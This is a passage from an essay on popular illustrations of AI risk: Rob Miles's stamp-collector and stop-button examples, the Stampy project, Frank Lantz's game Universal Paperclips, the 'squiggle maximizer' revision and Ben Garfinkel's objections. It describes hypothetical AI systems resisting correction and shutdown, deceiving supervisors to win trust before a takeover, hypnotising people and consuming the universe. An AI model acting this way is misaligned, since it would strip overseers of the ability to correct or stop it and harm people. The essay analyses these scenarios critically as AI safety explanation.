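The obvious objection is that no real system could have such a model or search so widely. A short e-mail of about 1,000 characters, stored in 8,000 bits, has 2 to the power of 8,000 possible settings of those bits. That number has more than 2,400 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The device would have to consider every such message, predict how each recipient would react, and do the same for everything else it could send that year. Its model would also have to include the device itself, which is part of the world.

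Miles addressed a version of this objection in his interview with Ben Byford. He agreed that perfect generality is impossible, because no agent could cope with an environment that was complete chaos. But he said an agent only has to act well in our universe, which is regular enough for past experience to be a good guide. He suggested thinking of a general AI as a narrow AI whose one subject is the physical world. Programs had already become somewhat more general. Stockfish plays only chess, AlphaZero could learn chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess), and MuZero could learn Atari video games as well.

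Chess supports his reply up to a point. No computer can list all possible games, yet chess programs beat every human player by searching a tiny, well-chosen part of them. A rough stamp collector could likewise do damage without finding the best plan, because it would still prefer more stamps to fewer. But a chess program knows the rules exactly and can practise against itself millions of times. Nobody can rehearse seizing the world's factories that way, and Muehlhauser's point about slow real-world experiments applies here too. A rough search might also miss the most harmful plans. Miles's reply shows that an imperfect device could still be dangerous, but not how good it would have to be.

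Current AI agents search differently from the device. Most use a language model to propose a few plausible next steps, and the model learned what is plausible largely from text that people wrote. Agents might come to behave more like the stamp collector as they get better at pursuing goals over long periods, but we can't tell from the formula whether they will.

When Byford remarked that solving the world's problems with general AI sounded like science fiction, Miles said he often heard this objection. He granted that most predictions in science fiction don't come true, but argued that every important prediction about technology that did come true had sounded like science fiction beforehand, so the resemblance can't make a claim less likely. He asked Byford to imagine telling someone 50 or 100 years earlier that everyone would carry a computer a million times more powerful than all the computers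 then on earth. Miles's argument is a good reason not to dismiss the stamp collector for sounding like science fiction, but it doesn't support the prediction itself, since many false predictions have sounded like science fiction too.

### Is it really so inhuman?

Dalcol agreed that a machine like this would be dangerous but objected to the explanation. As Dalcol retells it, the device is dangerous because it isn't human and can't make ethical decisions. But people have also destroyed other people to maximize a quantity. Dalcol's example is colonialism, in which "humans committed several genocides to maximize sugar" (with the spelling corrected). According to the thread, refusing to see any likeness is a way to avoid facing human failings.

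The comparison is strong, and it supports the warning more than it undermines it. If people capable of sympathy could treat others as raw material for a profitable crop, a machine with no sympathy is hardly more reassuring. But the comparison does weaken the suggestion that making a machine more human would make it safe. Dalcol asked which human the designers would copy, and the video's example leaves that question open.

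Dalcol also argued that picturing the height of intelligence as finding the absolute best solution is a cultural habit, traced in the thread to a European ideal of absolute rationality. Psychologists distinguish maximisers, who keep looking for the best option, from satisficers, who stop when they find one that is good enough. A satisficing device might take the first plan that brought in 20 stamps, which could well be the eBay auction. But as with Bostrom's machine that settles for 95 per cent confidence, the choice is not guaranteed to be harmless, because the plan to kill everyone also brings in at least 20 stamps.

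The thread's last argument is less convincing. Dalcol concluded that a general AI would probably end up subjective and rather human, because the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. That result limits what a system can prove, but the stamp collector only has to predict what will happen if it sends an e-mail. People make such predictions fairly well every day without a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic.

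### Why it wouldn't let you fix it

Miles returned to the subject in Computerphile's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2017), a nine-minute video released on 28 February as the first part of a series on AI safety research. According to the channel's summary, he moves on from the "Killer Stamp Collector" to look for a more concrete example of the problem.

The claim in the title is familiar from Bostrom's paperclip machine, and it also follows from the stamp collector's formula. Suppose the collector notices in February that S takes no account of crime, and starts to rewrite it. The device predicts that it would end the year with 5,000 honestly bought stamps under the new goal and 10 trillion under the old one. Although it would follow the new goal after the change, it judges both futures by the goal it has now, so it tries to stop him.

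Panasenco's *Paperclip Maximizer vs Stamp Collector* describes a comparison Miles uses to make a machine's resistance to being changed seem less strange. Someone offers you a pill that would make you unable to be happy until you murdered your children, and endlessly happy afterward. You would refuse because you care about your children now. The comparison works well for a machine that understands what a change to its code would do. A simpler program with no model of itself wouldn't anticipate the change and would have no reason to resist it.

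Later in the series, Miles used the example of a household robot with a stop button. The owner sends it to make a cup of tea, sees that it is about to run over a baby, and reaches for the button. If the robot gets 10 points for making tea and none for being switched off, it will keep its owner away from the button. If the owner raises the reward for being switched off to 20, the robot will try to get switched off straight away, perhaps by frightening someone. If both are worth exactly 10, the robot is indifferent between them, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any machine it makes.

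AI safety researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off and doesn't try to trick them out of doing so. Corrigibility is the property the stamp collector most obviously lacks. Miles appears to have suggested the word, which Soares, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI adopted for their technical work on the problem.

By 2021, Miles was saying that almost everyone in the field had given up on building machines the way the collector was built. He said that "putting the goal in and then hitting go is not a winning strategy". He thought it more promising to have the machine start out unsure of its goal and treat what people do as evidence about it, an approach Byford knew from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. If the owner of such a machine lunges for the stop button, that is evidence that its current plan is bad, and so a reason to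 stop. Byford objected that people can have bad values and do stupid things that hurt others, so a machine that learned from them wouldn't necessarily behave ethically. Miles agreed that serving many people at once was much harder, but he concentrated on one machine and one person because nobody had solved even that.

### The two videos of 2018

Miles had by then started his own YouTube channel, and in 2018 he used it to explain the first two steps of the argument separately. In *Intelligence and Stupidity: The Orthogonality Thesis*, he answers people who think that a machine clever enough to take over the world would see how stupid it is to collect stamps. He draws on a distinction that philosophers associate with David Hume, between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. However many facts a machine learns about stamps, they won't give it a reason to want something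 else unless it already has a goal that they bear on. On this view, a machine can be stupid in how it tries to get stamps, but its final goal can't be stupid in the same sense.

The formula makes this easy to see, because the facts are all in M and the goal is all in S. A programmer could leave M alone and replace S with a count of paperclips, or with the number of people who don't have cancer. If the programmer wrote the kinder-sounding cancer goal as "as few cases of cancer as possible", killing everyone would achieve a perfect score, a result also noted on LessWrong. But the device has separate places for facts and goals only because its designer put them there. A trained neural network gets its knowledge and goals from the same training, and nobody can simply remove one and keep the other.

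The other video, *Why Would AI Want to do Bad Things? Instrumental Convergence*, covers step 2, the means that are useful for almost any final goal, just as money is useful to people with very different ambitions.

In 2021, Byford suggested to Miles a goal that had little to do with people: predicting tomorrow's weather. Miles replied that a narrow system could do that, but that giving the job to a general AI would probably be "apocalyptic". More sensors make for better forecasts, so the machine would have a reason to cover every square inch of the planet with them. People are also unpredictable, so a machine with the goal of forecasting well for years to come would have a reason to make the world easier to predict. He allowed that we might be safe if its goal covered only the next day. Likewise, a stamp collector that ran for only ten minutes might just bid on eBay.

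### Miles and Stampy

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. According to the podcaster Soroush Pour, who interviewed him in November 2023, Yudkowsky's writing first convinced him to take AI safety seriously. Popular writing therefore helped to change Miles's own career, though he may have first heard of the subject elsewhere.

At the time of the interview, Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers and his most popular video had about 600,000 views. Pour called the channel the most popular series of videos on AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals that people want them to have. He also said that many of the people Miles had taught were working in advocacy, policy or technical research, but gave no count.

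Viewers of the videos tended to have more questions, and Miles started a project to answer them. Its mascot and original name were Stampy. The developers of Stampy describe it as a platform for educating people about the safety of AGI, or artificial general intelligence. They don't explain the name there, but a robot called Stampy, in a project started by the man who made videos about a stamp-collecting machine, is almost certainly a reference to the device. (The philosophers in Soares's story also talk about "stampyness", which is probably a coincidence.)

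Some people told the team that serious readers would find a cartoon robot too frivolous. The team built a plainer version of the site called Alignment.Wiki and later moved to aisafety.info. In AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, a description written for a funding website, the team says the site has hundreds of answers, including introductions to the basic arguments, summaries of technical work and responses to objections. People wrote the answers to common questions. For unusual ones, the team was building a chatbot that searches a database of research and cites its sources, and was trying to reduce how often it made things up.

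The project relied heavily on volunteers. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team asked specialists to advise on its coverage of their fields and invited developers to lead a redesign of the site. It also encouraged beginners to ask questions in monthly threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people interested in AI risk. Beginners needed no prior knowledge, though the team suggested they first watch a few of Miles's videos or read Urban's posts on Wait But Why.

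The team counted about 20,000 unique visitors a month around 2023, before it had made much effort to attract them, and expected many more once Miles promoted the site in his videos. In *Keep Stampy Alive*, a later appeal for donations by Stampys AI Safety Info, the team wrote that Stampy was "about to die". It had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and kept only a skeleton crew, which still planned to finish a video with Miles and a chatbot that would satisfy MIRI. The appeal had raised $395 of the $40,000 it asked for.

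## Universal Paperclips: the player as the machine, October 2017

Frank Lantz, a game designer who then directed the Game Center at New York University, made *Universal Paperclips* and released it free on the web on 9 October 2017. People play as a dangerous machine, rather than looking at one from the outside as Urban's readers and Miles's viewers do. The game opens with a count of zero paperclips and a button for making one. A player who finishes it turns all the matter in the universe into paperclips.

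Universal Paperclips is an incremental game, or clicker, in which the player makes a number grow and buys ways to make it grow faster. The screen shows little except plain text, buttons and numbers.

### A weekend project

Lantz had been struggling to find time to make a game of his own while teaching, according to *2017*, an article in the series 50 Years of Text Games. A clicker looked manageable, and writing one would help him learn JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. He expected it to take a weekend, as Adam Rogers (2017) reported in Wired, but it took nine months.

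Lantz also liked the genre's terrible reputation. Several early clickers made fun of other games. The games scholar Ian Bogost made *Cow Clicker* (2010) to mock the Facebook games of the time. Players had one cow and could click it once every six hours. When Lantz told Bogost how to make it more fun, Bogost replied that it was meant not to be fun. A closer model for Lantz was *Kittens Game*, a clicker with many overlapping systems. In GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, he said he had wanted to make something similar but smaller.

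Lantz had been following the debate about AI safety and knew the paperclip maximizer thought experiment from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), a podcast interview, he said that he had already sat down to design a clicker when he saw that the thought experiment would suit it perfectly. People who play clickers become absorbed in a goal that has no value outside the game, so they would find out for themselves what it was like to be the AI. He told GamesBeat that he also liked the genre because people have no natural feel for exponential growth and a clicker lets them handle it directly.

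Hilary Lantz, a software designer married to the game's creator, Frank Lantz, worked out the equations for the growth curves, and the game designer Bennett Foddy made the display for the battles in space.

### Earning trust

In the first stage, the player runs a small business. Clips sell for 25 cents each at the start, and the player can change the price, buy wire and pay for advertising. The first AutoClipper, a machine that makes clips by itself, costs $5, according to the fan-written Universal Paperclips Wiki. Owning 75 AutoClippers unlocks MegaClippers, each 500 times as powerful. Later the player can trade shares and take over Global Fasteners, the company's biggest rival.

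At 2,000 clips, the machine begins to improve itself, within limits that its human supervisors set. They grant it points of trust, and each point pays for one more processor or one more unit of memory. Processors produce operations, which pay for research, and a unit of memory stores 1,000 of them. When the memory is full, the processors can produce creativity instead, which pays for other research. The rate comes from a line of the game's code that 50 Years of Text Games reprints:

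creativity rate = log₁₀(p) × p^1.1 + p − 1

Here p is the number of processors. The creativity rate is 0 with one processor, about 22 with ten and about 91 with thirty, so tripling the processors from ten to thirty more than quadruples it. Self-improvement brings increasing returns as long as the supervisors keep granting trust.

Making clips earns the player some trust, but each new point takes more clips than the last. The Universal Paperclips Wiki lists milestones at 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000 clips, and from 5,000 on, each is the sum of the two before it. The player starts with two points and has 26 after 196 million clips. At that rate, the hundredth point would come at about 570 sextillion (5.7 × 10²³) clips, or more than 70 trillion for every person alive, which is more than any company could sell.

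The player therefore has to please people in other ways. Writing a limerick earns one point of trust, curing cancer 10, bringing about world peace 12, solving global warming 15 and curing male baldness 20. The list also includes coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for getting machines to want what humanity would want, which Urban thought was the best proposal he had found. In the game, it is another way to gain the management's trust, earning one point and making the larger projects available.

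Projects of all kinds supply 66 points, and the player can buy the last few with cash gifts to the supervisors. The first gift costs $500,000, and each one after that costs twice as much as the one before. A player who has made 196 million clips could reach 100 like this:

26 (clips) + 66 (projects) − 1 (spent on hypnotic advertising) + 9 (gifts) = 100

The nine gifts cost $255.5 million altogether.

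At 100 points of trust, the player can release the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". Designing them takes 70,000 operations, which the player can store only by using the supervisors' trust to add memory. Once the drones are released, money, customers and trust no longer matter. The player gets no explanation of what has happened to everybody. In the code, the variable "humanFlag" is 0 from then on. New processors now come from the player's drones. A relaxed player reaches this point in three to five hours, and an expert in less than one.

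### From the Earth to the last clip

The second stage begins with six octillion (6 × 10²⁷) grams of available matter, about the mass of the Earth. Harvester drones collect it, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips. Clips are now also the currency. The first drone costs a million of them and the first factory 100 million. A factory uses 200 megawatts and a drone uses 1, while a solar farm supplies 50. 50 Years of Text Games shows a game in progress with 18 factories, 3,356 drones and 179 solar farms, which comes to 6,956 megawatts used and 8,950 produced. The player also decides how the drones divide their time between working and thinking. Once there is no matter left to gather, the drones may get bored, and the player has to spend creativity to entertain them.

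Leaving the planet takes five octillion clips. A real paperclip weighs about a gram, so that many would have most of the Earth's mass. The player then launches probes that copy themselves, and divides a limited number of points among their abilities, such as speed, self-replication and resistance to hazards. These points are also called trust, but now the player grants them to the probes. Every increase in trust raises the risk of value drift, in which some of the probes stop caring about paperclips. When there are a million of these Drifters, the player can arm the remaining probes to fight them. In another playthrough, shown in 50 Years of Text Games, 2,385 probes have produced 77.6 octillion descendants. About one in thirteen of those descendants has been lost to value drift, five times as many as have died in combat.

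If the player wins the war and uses up the universe, the Emperor of Drift sends a message offering exile in a new world. Accepting restarts the game in another universe, with a 10 per cent bonus to demand or creativity. If the player refuses, they wipe out the Drifters and then take apart the probes, drones, factories, processors and memory to recover the last of the wire, enough for about a hundred clips. According to Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Disassemble Memory*, the player has to make these clips by hand, using the button from the opening screen, before the credits and the closing song.

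It isn't obvious which ending a real paperclip maximizer would choose. If its goal covered clips in every universe, exile would be much better, because a new universe could supply another enormous pile, while refusing yields relatively few more clips. It would refuse if its goal covered only this universe, and it might refuse if it thought the Emperor was lying. Even a goal as simple as "as many paperclips as possible" leaves its designers to specify which universes count.

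### 184 doublings

The final count is 30 septendecillion paperclips, or 3 × 10⁵⁵. Let *d* be the number of times a single clip would have to double to reach it:

2^d = 3 × 10⁵⁵

d = log₁₀(3 × 10⁵⁵) / log₁₀(2) = 55.477 / 0.30103 ≈ 184.3

The table gives the same calculation for earlier points in the game. The HypnoDrones figure is based on the player described above, and other players may release them somewhat sooner or later.

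| Point in the game | Clips | Doublings from one clip |
|---|---|---|
| The machine starts improving itself | 2,000 | 11 |
| The player releases the HypnoDrones | 196 million | 28 |
| The player can afford to leave the Earth | 5 octillion | 92 |
| No matter remains | 30 septendecillion | 184 |

People matter to the player only for the first 28 doublings of the clip count, about 15 per cent of the doublings in the game. Turning the Earth into clips takes half of the doublings, and the rest of the universe takes the other half. Someone making the final number of clips by hand, at ten clicks a second, would need about 7 × 10³⁶ times the present age of the universe.

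Near the end of the game, the paperclip count is too large for JavaScript to store exactly. The next number it can represent after 3 × 10⁵⁵ is about 5 × 10³⁹ higher, so adding one clip does not change the stored count. Lantz had to write code that overwrote individual digits on the screen so that players could see their last clips arrive one at a time.

The arithmetic also explains an experience described in a Vice essay. The writer's friend had spent a long time looking at a line showing he had explored 0.000000000000% of the universe, and then within a few hours it rose to 20 per cent. While that line shows only zeros, at least 46 doublings remain. At 0.0066 per cent, the figure in the game with the 2,385 probes, about 14 remain. Anyone judging progress by the percentage would have thought nothing was happening until more than two-thirds of the doublings were over.

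The best lesson the game teaches about a fast takeoff is how late a steady exponential process becomes noticeable, which players feel for themselves. But the curve is exponential because Frank and Hilary Lantz designed it that way, so the game isn't evidence of whether a real AI's abilities would grow like this. The curve also isn't very smooth, as Vice pointed out, because a player who picks the wrong upgrades can be stuck for days. In terms of Bostrom's takeoff model, recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) keeps rising until the player finds the next invention.

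### Behaving like a maximizer

Lantz said in PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before* that he hoped the game would be "playable philosophy". The philosophy is mainly the orthogonality thesis, the first step of the argument. He used the player as his example, telling Y Combinator that an intelligent person playing the game becomes "completely and utterly entranced" by an arbitrary wish to make paperclips.

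The game is a good answer to people who find it absurd that anything clever could care about paperclips, since by the second hour they care about them too. It is weaker as evidence for the thesis, because Lantz said in the same interview that the only reason to make the number go up is that it is fun. In that case, fun (or whatever else the player wants from an evening) is the final goal, and paperclips are an instrumental one. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, a human player can only pretend to care about nothing but paperclips, and will usually leave the computer if their child starts crying.

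For a million creativity, the machine adds a line to its limerick: "If is follows ought, it'll do what they thought". The joke depends on the "if", because facts alone don't supply a goal, as Miles explained in his video on orthogonality.

Instrumental convergence, the second step of the argument, takes up most of the playing time. Players trade shares and take over Global Fasteners without being told to, because money buys wire and machines, and they stop once money is useless. Vice compared this with the "basic drives" that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected in almost any advanced AI, such as self-preservation, self-improvement and hoarding, and noted that people who play a lot of games already behave this way. Lantz did write the list of things to buy, and a player who was content just to sell paperclips would never see the rest of the game. But players can see for themselves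 why each purchase helps, while Bostrom's readers get only a general statement that resources are useful.

The last minutes of the game show the difference between final and instrumental goals better than anything in Urban's or Miles's work. Processors, factories and memory were valuable because they made clips. When the only matter left is in the machines, the player scraps them one after another, including the memory. The machine protected itself throughout the game only as a way to get more paperclips.

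The player gains the trust of the machine's human keepers before taking over, as the AI does in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Lantz told PCGamesInsider.biz that he had this sequence in mind from the start. The player would do amazing things for the keepers, then throw it all "under the bus as soon as you could". Yudkowsky noted the same feature to Wired, and approved of the machine building its drones but not releasing them until it is ready.

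The comparison is inexact, partly because first-time players are usually not deceiving anyone. They cure cancer to get more memory, and may have no idea what the HypnoDrones will do. They are more like Bostrom's AI that honestly pleases its sponsor until it discovers electrodes than a machine with a secret plan, although anyone who plays again knows what the cancer cure is for. Lantz's rules also make winning trust the only way to grow, whereas Bostrom argued that a clever machine would choose to win it. The patience that Yudkowsky praised is compulsory, because players can't release the HypnoDrones before they have 100 points. They also can't spend the company's hundreds of millions of dollars on extra computers without permission, which a real machine might well try.

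Value drift is the game's most original idea. Halfway through, the player becomes the supervisor and must decide how much freedom to give probes that might stop sharing their maker's goal. The problem resembles inner misalignment, though nothing in the game suggests that the probes learn their goals through training. A superintelligence should also handle the problem better than the player does. A paperclip maximizer would have every reason to copy its goal exactly, check the copies, and send out fewer probes if it couldn't do so. But the game needs an enemy by this point, and there are no people left to fill that role.

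### No off switch and no mistake

Almost nothing in the game resists the player until the Drifters appear. No supervisor inspects the machine, refuses a gift, asks what the drones are for or tries to switch it off. Yudkowsky defended the lack of a war, telling Wired that there is no long fight with the humans because the AI is too clever to get into one. The novelist Charles Yu, quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, likewise expected that people wouldn't be the protagonists of a machine takeover and that it might not resemble a story at all. Bostrom had said something similar about fiction in 2014.

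They are probably right about the day the drones go out, but nobody defends how easily the machine gets that far. Throughout the first stage it is weak enough to stop, yet its owners watch it buy a monopoly and develop a way to hypnotise their customers. Urban at least gave Turry's engineers reasons for the risk they took, while Lantz's supervisors have only a score that rises when someone gives them money. This works well as satire, but players learn very little from it about how real companies and governments might fail to notice such a machine, or how they might catch it in time.

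The player also never finds out that the goal was a mistake. Bostrom's programmers, Turry's makers and the stamp collector all wanted something other than what they asked for. In Lantz's game, nobody says what the owners of the paperclip business wanted, how the machine got its goal or what they should have done instead. This fits the machine's point of view, since a maximizer wouldn't consider its goal a mistake. But the danger seems to come from ambition in general, and a player who has never heard of Bostrom could finish the game without learning that it has anything to do with how people design AI.

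Bostrom worried about a machine that knew how much harm it was doing and had no reason to stop. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* used the game to introduce his argument, but explained that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals might not realise how much harm it was doing. The game corrects this common misreading by putting players in a similar position to Bostrom's machine. When they release the drones for a second time, they know what will happen to everyone, but they do it anyway because they want to reach the next stage.

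### How many people played

About 450,000 people played the game in its first 11 days, and most of them finished it, according to Wired. Hot Gamez News' *On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018) reported that Lantz put the total at about 1.2 million by April 2018. 50 Years of Text Games later put it at two million. If the first two numbers are comparable, more than a third of the people who played in the first six months started in the first 11 days.

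The claim that most people finished matters more than it would for an ordinary game, because the takeover, the probes and the drift all come later. Someone who stops after an hour may have seen only a paperclip business. All of these figures measure reach, and they don't show how many players were hearing about AI risk for the first time. Surveys would be needed to find out whether anyone names the game as a route into the field.

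Lantz thought he had been lucky with the timing. "The meme weather was good for me," he told Neima Jahromi (2019) of The New Yorker, explaining that there was just enough public discussion of AI safety when the game came out. Jahromi's article is titled *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of Clicker Games*, and most serious critics shared her surprise that the genre had such depths. Rogers, in Wired, admired Lantz for making more of a type of game that people looked down on. Critics disagreed about what the philosophy was.

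### AI, business or clicking

The simplest reading is that the game is about AI. Yudkowsky thought its basic picture of a superintelligence was probably right, and that it was good at conveying what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human". The essay in Vice gives some reason to doubt that it conveys this. Its writer felt fear and grief while taking the machine apart, and guilt at clicking too quickly through the last few inches of wire. A paperclip maximizer would feel none of this unless doing so produced more clips. Lantz's machine has no face or voice, so he avoided Urban's mistake of humanizing Turry by calling it "she", but the player still brings human feelings to the machine.

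Other critics saw a satire of business. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, published by the digital art organisation Rhizome, called the thought experiment a horror story about accumulation and complained that Bostrom had criticised the race to build AI without addressing the economic system behind it. A reviewer quoted by 50 Years of Text Games went further, saying that capitalism and the financial markets already form an intelligence we can't control, which is subjecting the planet to the logic of profit.

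The first stage supports this reading of the game as a satire of business very well. The supervisors hand over power because the machine makes money, advertising gradually turns into hypnosis, and the player stops asking why anyone needs so many paperclips. Vice wondered what a world with 30,000 per cent demand for them would look like, and suggested paperclip houses and paperclip religions. The satire fits the later stages less well. A business needs paying customers, but the paperclip maximizer gives up money at the first opportunity and then makes nearly all of its clips for nobody. Rhizome itself noted that players have to retrain themselves early on to care about clips and not wealth. Companies that pursue growth at any cost are a good example of a badly chosen goal, but they depend on people in a way that the machine in the second stage doesn't.

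Rhizome also doubted the AI scenario, asking whether an AI capable of such intricate plans would still be unable to interpret its creators' intentions. It thought an advanced AI would more likely treat humanity as a resource and give us something to click. The first objection fails because, again, an AI could understand people without caring about them. The second is funnier, and a little more worrying, but machines in the game make so many more clips than people can that people would be useful as a resource mainly for the matter in them. A fast human clicker might make ten clips a second, while the MegaClippers that a good player owns in the first stage make about 1,500 and the factories in the second stage make quadrillions.

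A third group of critics were more interested in why they couldn't stop playing. In Vice, Emanuel Maiberg wrote that his mistakes the night before were taking his phone to bed, opening Twitter and clicking on Lantz's link. The Verge advised people not to start if they had anything important to do that day or the next. 50 Years of Text Games quotes one critic who asked whether a game that uses manipulative tricks can really be a commentary on them.

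Lantz had partly answered that criticism in his design. Players of the web version can't spend money and don't have to recruit their friends, and the game ends. However, he later sold a phone version with the slogan "You won't be able to stop". The player's compulsion is also a slightly misleading guide to the machine, because someone still clicking at three in the morning wants to sleep but can't stop, whereas the paperclip maximizer has only one goal and so no such conflict.

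### What Lantz wanted players to notice

Lantz didn't choose between these readings. When PCGamesInsider.biz asked whether the game was about consumerism, he said all those themes were in it, though he hadn't set out to convey a specific message. He was interested in the gap between what people can do and what they should do, and in whether they can direct their power to change the world. He also wanted the game to be fun in the way good science fiction is.

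He explained his purpose most fully to Y Combinator in December 2018. He wanted the game to hook players until they would die for a goal they hadn't invented. Then he wanted them to "lean back", find this interesting, and wonder what else in their lives was like that. His examples were checking a bank account and checking Twitter. On this account, the paperclip maximizer is a way of thinking about human goals as much as a warning about machines. On this view, the three groups of critics had each stepped back and considered a different subject.

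When the interviewer asked whether the average player took away such lessons, Lantz admitted that he might be describing "something that's not really happening". Maiberg, for example, enjoyed the game so much that it embarrassed him, and he wrote that he couldn't work out what Lantz was trying to say.

Schmalzer's paper *The Ontology of Incremental Games* argues that incremental games cast the player as a computer, and that someone who plays *Universal Paperclips* learns to think like the machine. Schmalzer based this on an analysis of the game, which is a reasonable way to find out what it invites players to do. To find out what they learned, a researcher would need to ask them before and after playing, and again some months later, whether a very intelligent machine could have a stupid goal. Even players who had learned to think like a paperclip maximizer might be no more worried about AI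 afterwards.

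## How the three versions compare, and how researchers revised the story

Turry, the stamp collector and *Universal Paperclips* illustrate the same argument, but they differ in where the machine gets its power and what people could have done about it.

| | Turry | The stamp collector | *Universal Paperclips* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal is it? | The engineers wrote it | The collector wrote it, as a count of stamps | Nobody explains where it came from, and the player adopts it |
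| How does the machine become powerful? | It improves itself, then uses an hour online to escape | It has all its ability from the start | It earns trust and spends it on processors and memory |
| Does it deceive people? | Yes, by playing dumb | Yes, if deceit brings in more stamps | First-time players usually don't mean to, but returning players know the plan |
| How fast do things happen? | A month passes between the escape and the deaths | The plan runs for a fixed period, such as a year | The takeover comes after three to five hours of play |
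| What do people do? | They break their own safety rule to keep up with competitors | The collector switches it on, and may try to fix it too late | They hand over power in return for profits, cures and gifts |
| What should the audience conclude? | A machine can kill everyone without hating anyone | A machine with a simple goal doesn't think like a person | An intelligent player can come to care about a worthless goal |

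The three versions differ most on steps 3 and 4 of the argument, the machine's rise to power and its deception. The stamp collector version leaves out takeoff, and someone who has only played the game may picture a long campaign to win people's trust. Later criticism therefore applies to some versions more than others.

People have very little to do in the game. Jahromi mentions in a New Yorker article, which Jayson_Virissimo (2019) shared on LessWrong, that the filmmaker Alberto Roldán was writing a film version with human characters. Roldán saw the machine's keepers as very rich technology executives who don't want to question what is making them rich and tell themselves it is healing the world. This would give the keepers a motive, which Lantz had left out.

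### From paperclips to squiggles

Yudkowsky thinks many people drew the wrong lesson from the paperclip maximizer. According to a historical note on LessWrong, they thought it was about an AI whose makers had told it to make paperclips, and concluded that people should be careful what they ask for. He has since said that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to people. LessWrong now calls its entry "Squiggle Maximizer", after imaginary molecules shaped like tiny paperclips. The new name makes the misreading harder because nobody would ask an AI to make squiggles.

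A machine trained on millions of examples of helping someone might come to value some feature that those examples happened to share, rather than the helping itself. Once it was free to act, it would produce that feature in whatever form took the fewest resources, which might be a microscopic squiggle of matter. Checking the makers' instructions for a mistake would not explain the squiggles, because the machine's goal would have come from its training and not from those instructions.

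Of the three works, the stamp collector most encourages the reading that Yudkowsky rejects, because its goal is one term in a formula and the device follows it exactly. Urban's story encourages it too, since Robotica asks for as many notes as possible and Urban lists kind-sounding goals that end badly, but Turry's training could have produced a goal that nobody wrote. The game doesn't establish whether anyone asked for the paperclips, though a player who spends an evening making them will probably assume that somebody did. Its Drifters, the probes that abandon the goal of making paperclips, are closer to Yudkowsky's point.

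His correction is more convincing as advice about AI than as history. LessWrong paraphrases his statement without quoting it, and Bostrom's programmers in 2003 did make a mistake in designing the goal. Much of the entry also still fits the old reading, since its other examples, such as eliminating cancer or making people smile, are goals somebody might well have chosen.

The entry's editors have also softened its conclusion. According to LessWrong's record of changes, the entry used to say that any future general AI must have something close to human values "if it is not to destroy us". The current version covers only an AI with full power over everything it could ever reach, and says that without such values it would destroy most of the future's potential. This is a weaker version of step 5, since a machine could waste most of the universe on squiggles and still leave some people alive.

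### Ben Garfinkel's objections

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He thought working on AI safety or governance was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but he had come to doubt the classic case for it. He explained why in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

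Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis and had no patience with opinion pieces saying that such a smart machine would know we didn't want paperclips. But he was uneasy about deliberately silly thought experiments, and found it suspicious that nobody could describe the danger in realistic detail, as people can with pandemics or climate change.

His first objection was to step 3. He thought the classic stories assumed a "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI stays narrow and fairly unimportant for years, and then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system with roughly the abilities of a human mind. This jump comes before the rise from human ability to superintelligence that Bostrom's takeoff model describes. Garfinkel could not remember anything in Bostrom's book that compared a sudden arrival of such a system with a gradual one.

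Garfinkel considered gradual progress more plausible. AI systems might take on a wider range of tasks each year, so that by the time one could do everything a person can, it would already be much better than people at most things and would exist alongside other very capable systems. Or, as Drexler had argued, specialised systems might perform most tasks, and very general ones might never matter much. In either case, people would probably see small failures before large ones. Garfinkel compared this with climate change, which governments handle badly but would handle far worse if it happened overnight.

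All three popular works have something like a brain in a box, and no rival AI opposes it except in the game, where its own probes eventually rebel. Since 2020, companies have released a long series of increasingly general models, and researchers have caught them misbehaving in small ways, so Garfinkel's picture has held up better on this point.

Garfinkel also objected to the idea that engineers first make a machine intelligent and then have to find the right goal for it before a deadline. Unlike the stamp collector's formula, trained systems have no separate place for the goal. He gave the example of a robot that learns to clean houses. If its makers rewarded it only for removing dust, it would rip open cushions to reach the dust inside and throw out dusty valuables. They would notice this long before the robot became superintelligent, and nobody would buy it. To make a robot that can clean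 a house at all, they need better ways of teaching it what people want, so progress on goals and progress on ability depend on each other.

This reply is strong when a machine's failures are obvious, but weaker when people can't easily judge the results. Garfinkel recognised this, using the AI researcher Paul Christiano's example of an AI that plans cities. Such a system might work well enough for people to use it, but pursue something slightly different from what they wanted without anyone noticing for years.

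Garfinkel's third objection was to step 2, Bostrom's claim that most possible final goals would lead a machine to behave dangerously. Garfinkel pointed out that most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one way has them all closed, and yet planes fly with closed windows. He is right that the outcome depends on which designs engineers are likely to choose. But an engineer can see an open window, whereas people can't yet look inside a trained system and read its goal in the same way, so they may have less control over which goals they get.

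Søren Elverlin, who defended the older arguments, recorded 80 minutes of video in response. In *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI*, he said that several arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in Bostrom's book or in the debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would improve. He also complained that an interview makes it hard to tell which text someone is criticising. This is a fair defence of Bostrom and Yudkowsky but a weaker defence of the parable, because people may remember an argument from Turry that is missing from Bostrom's book.

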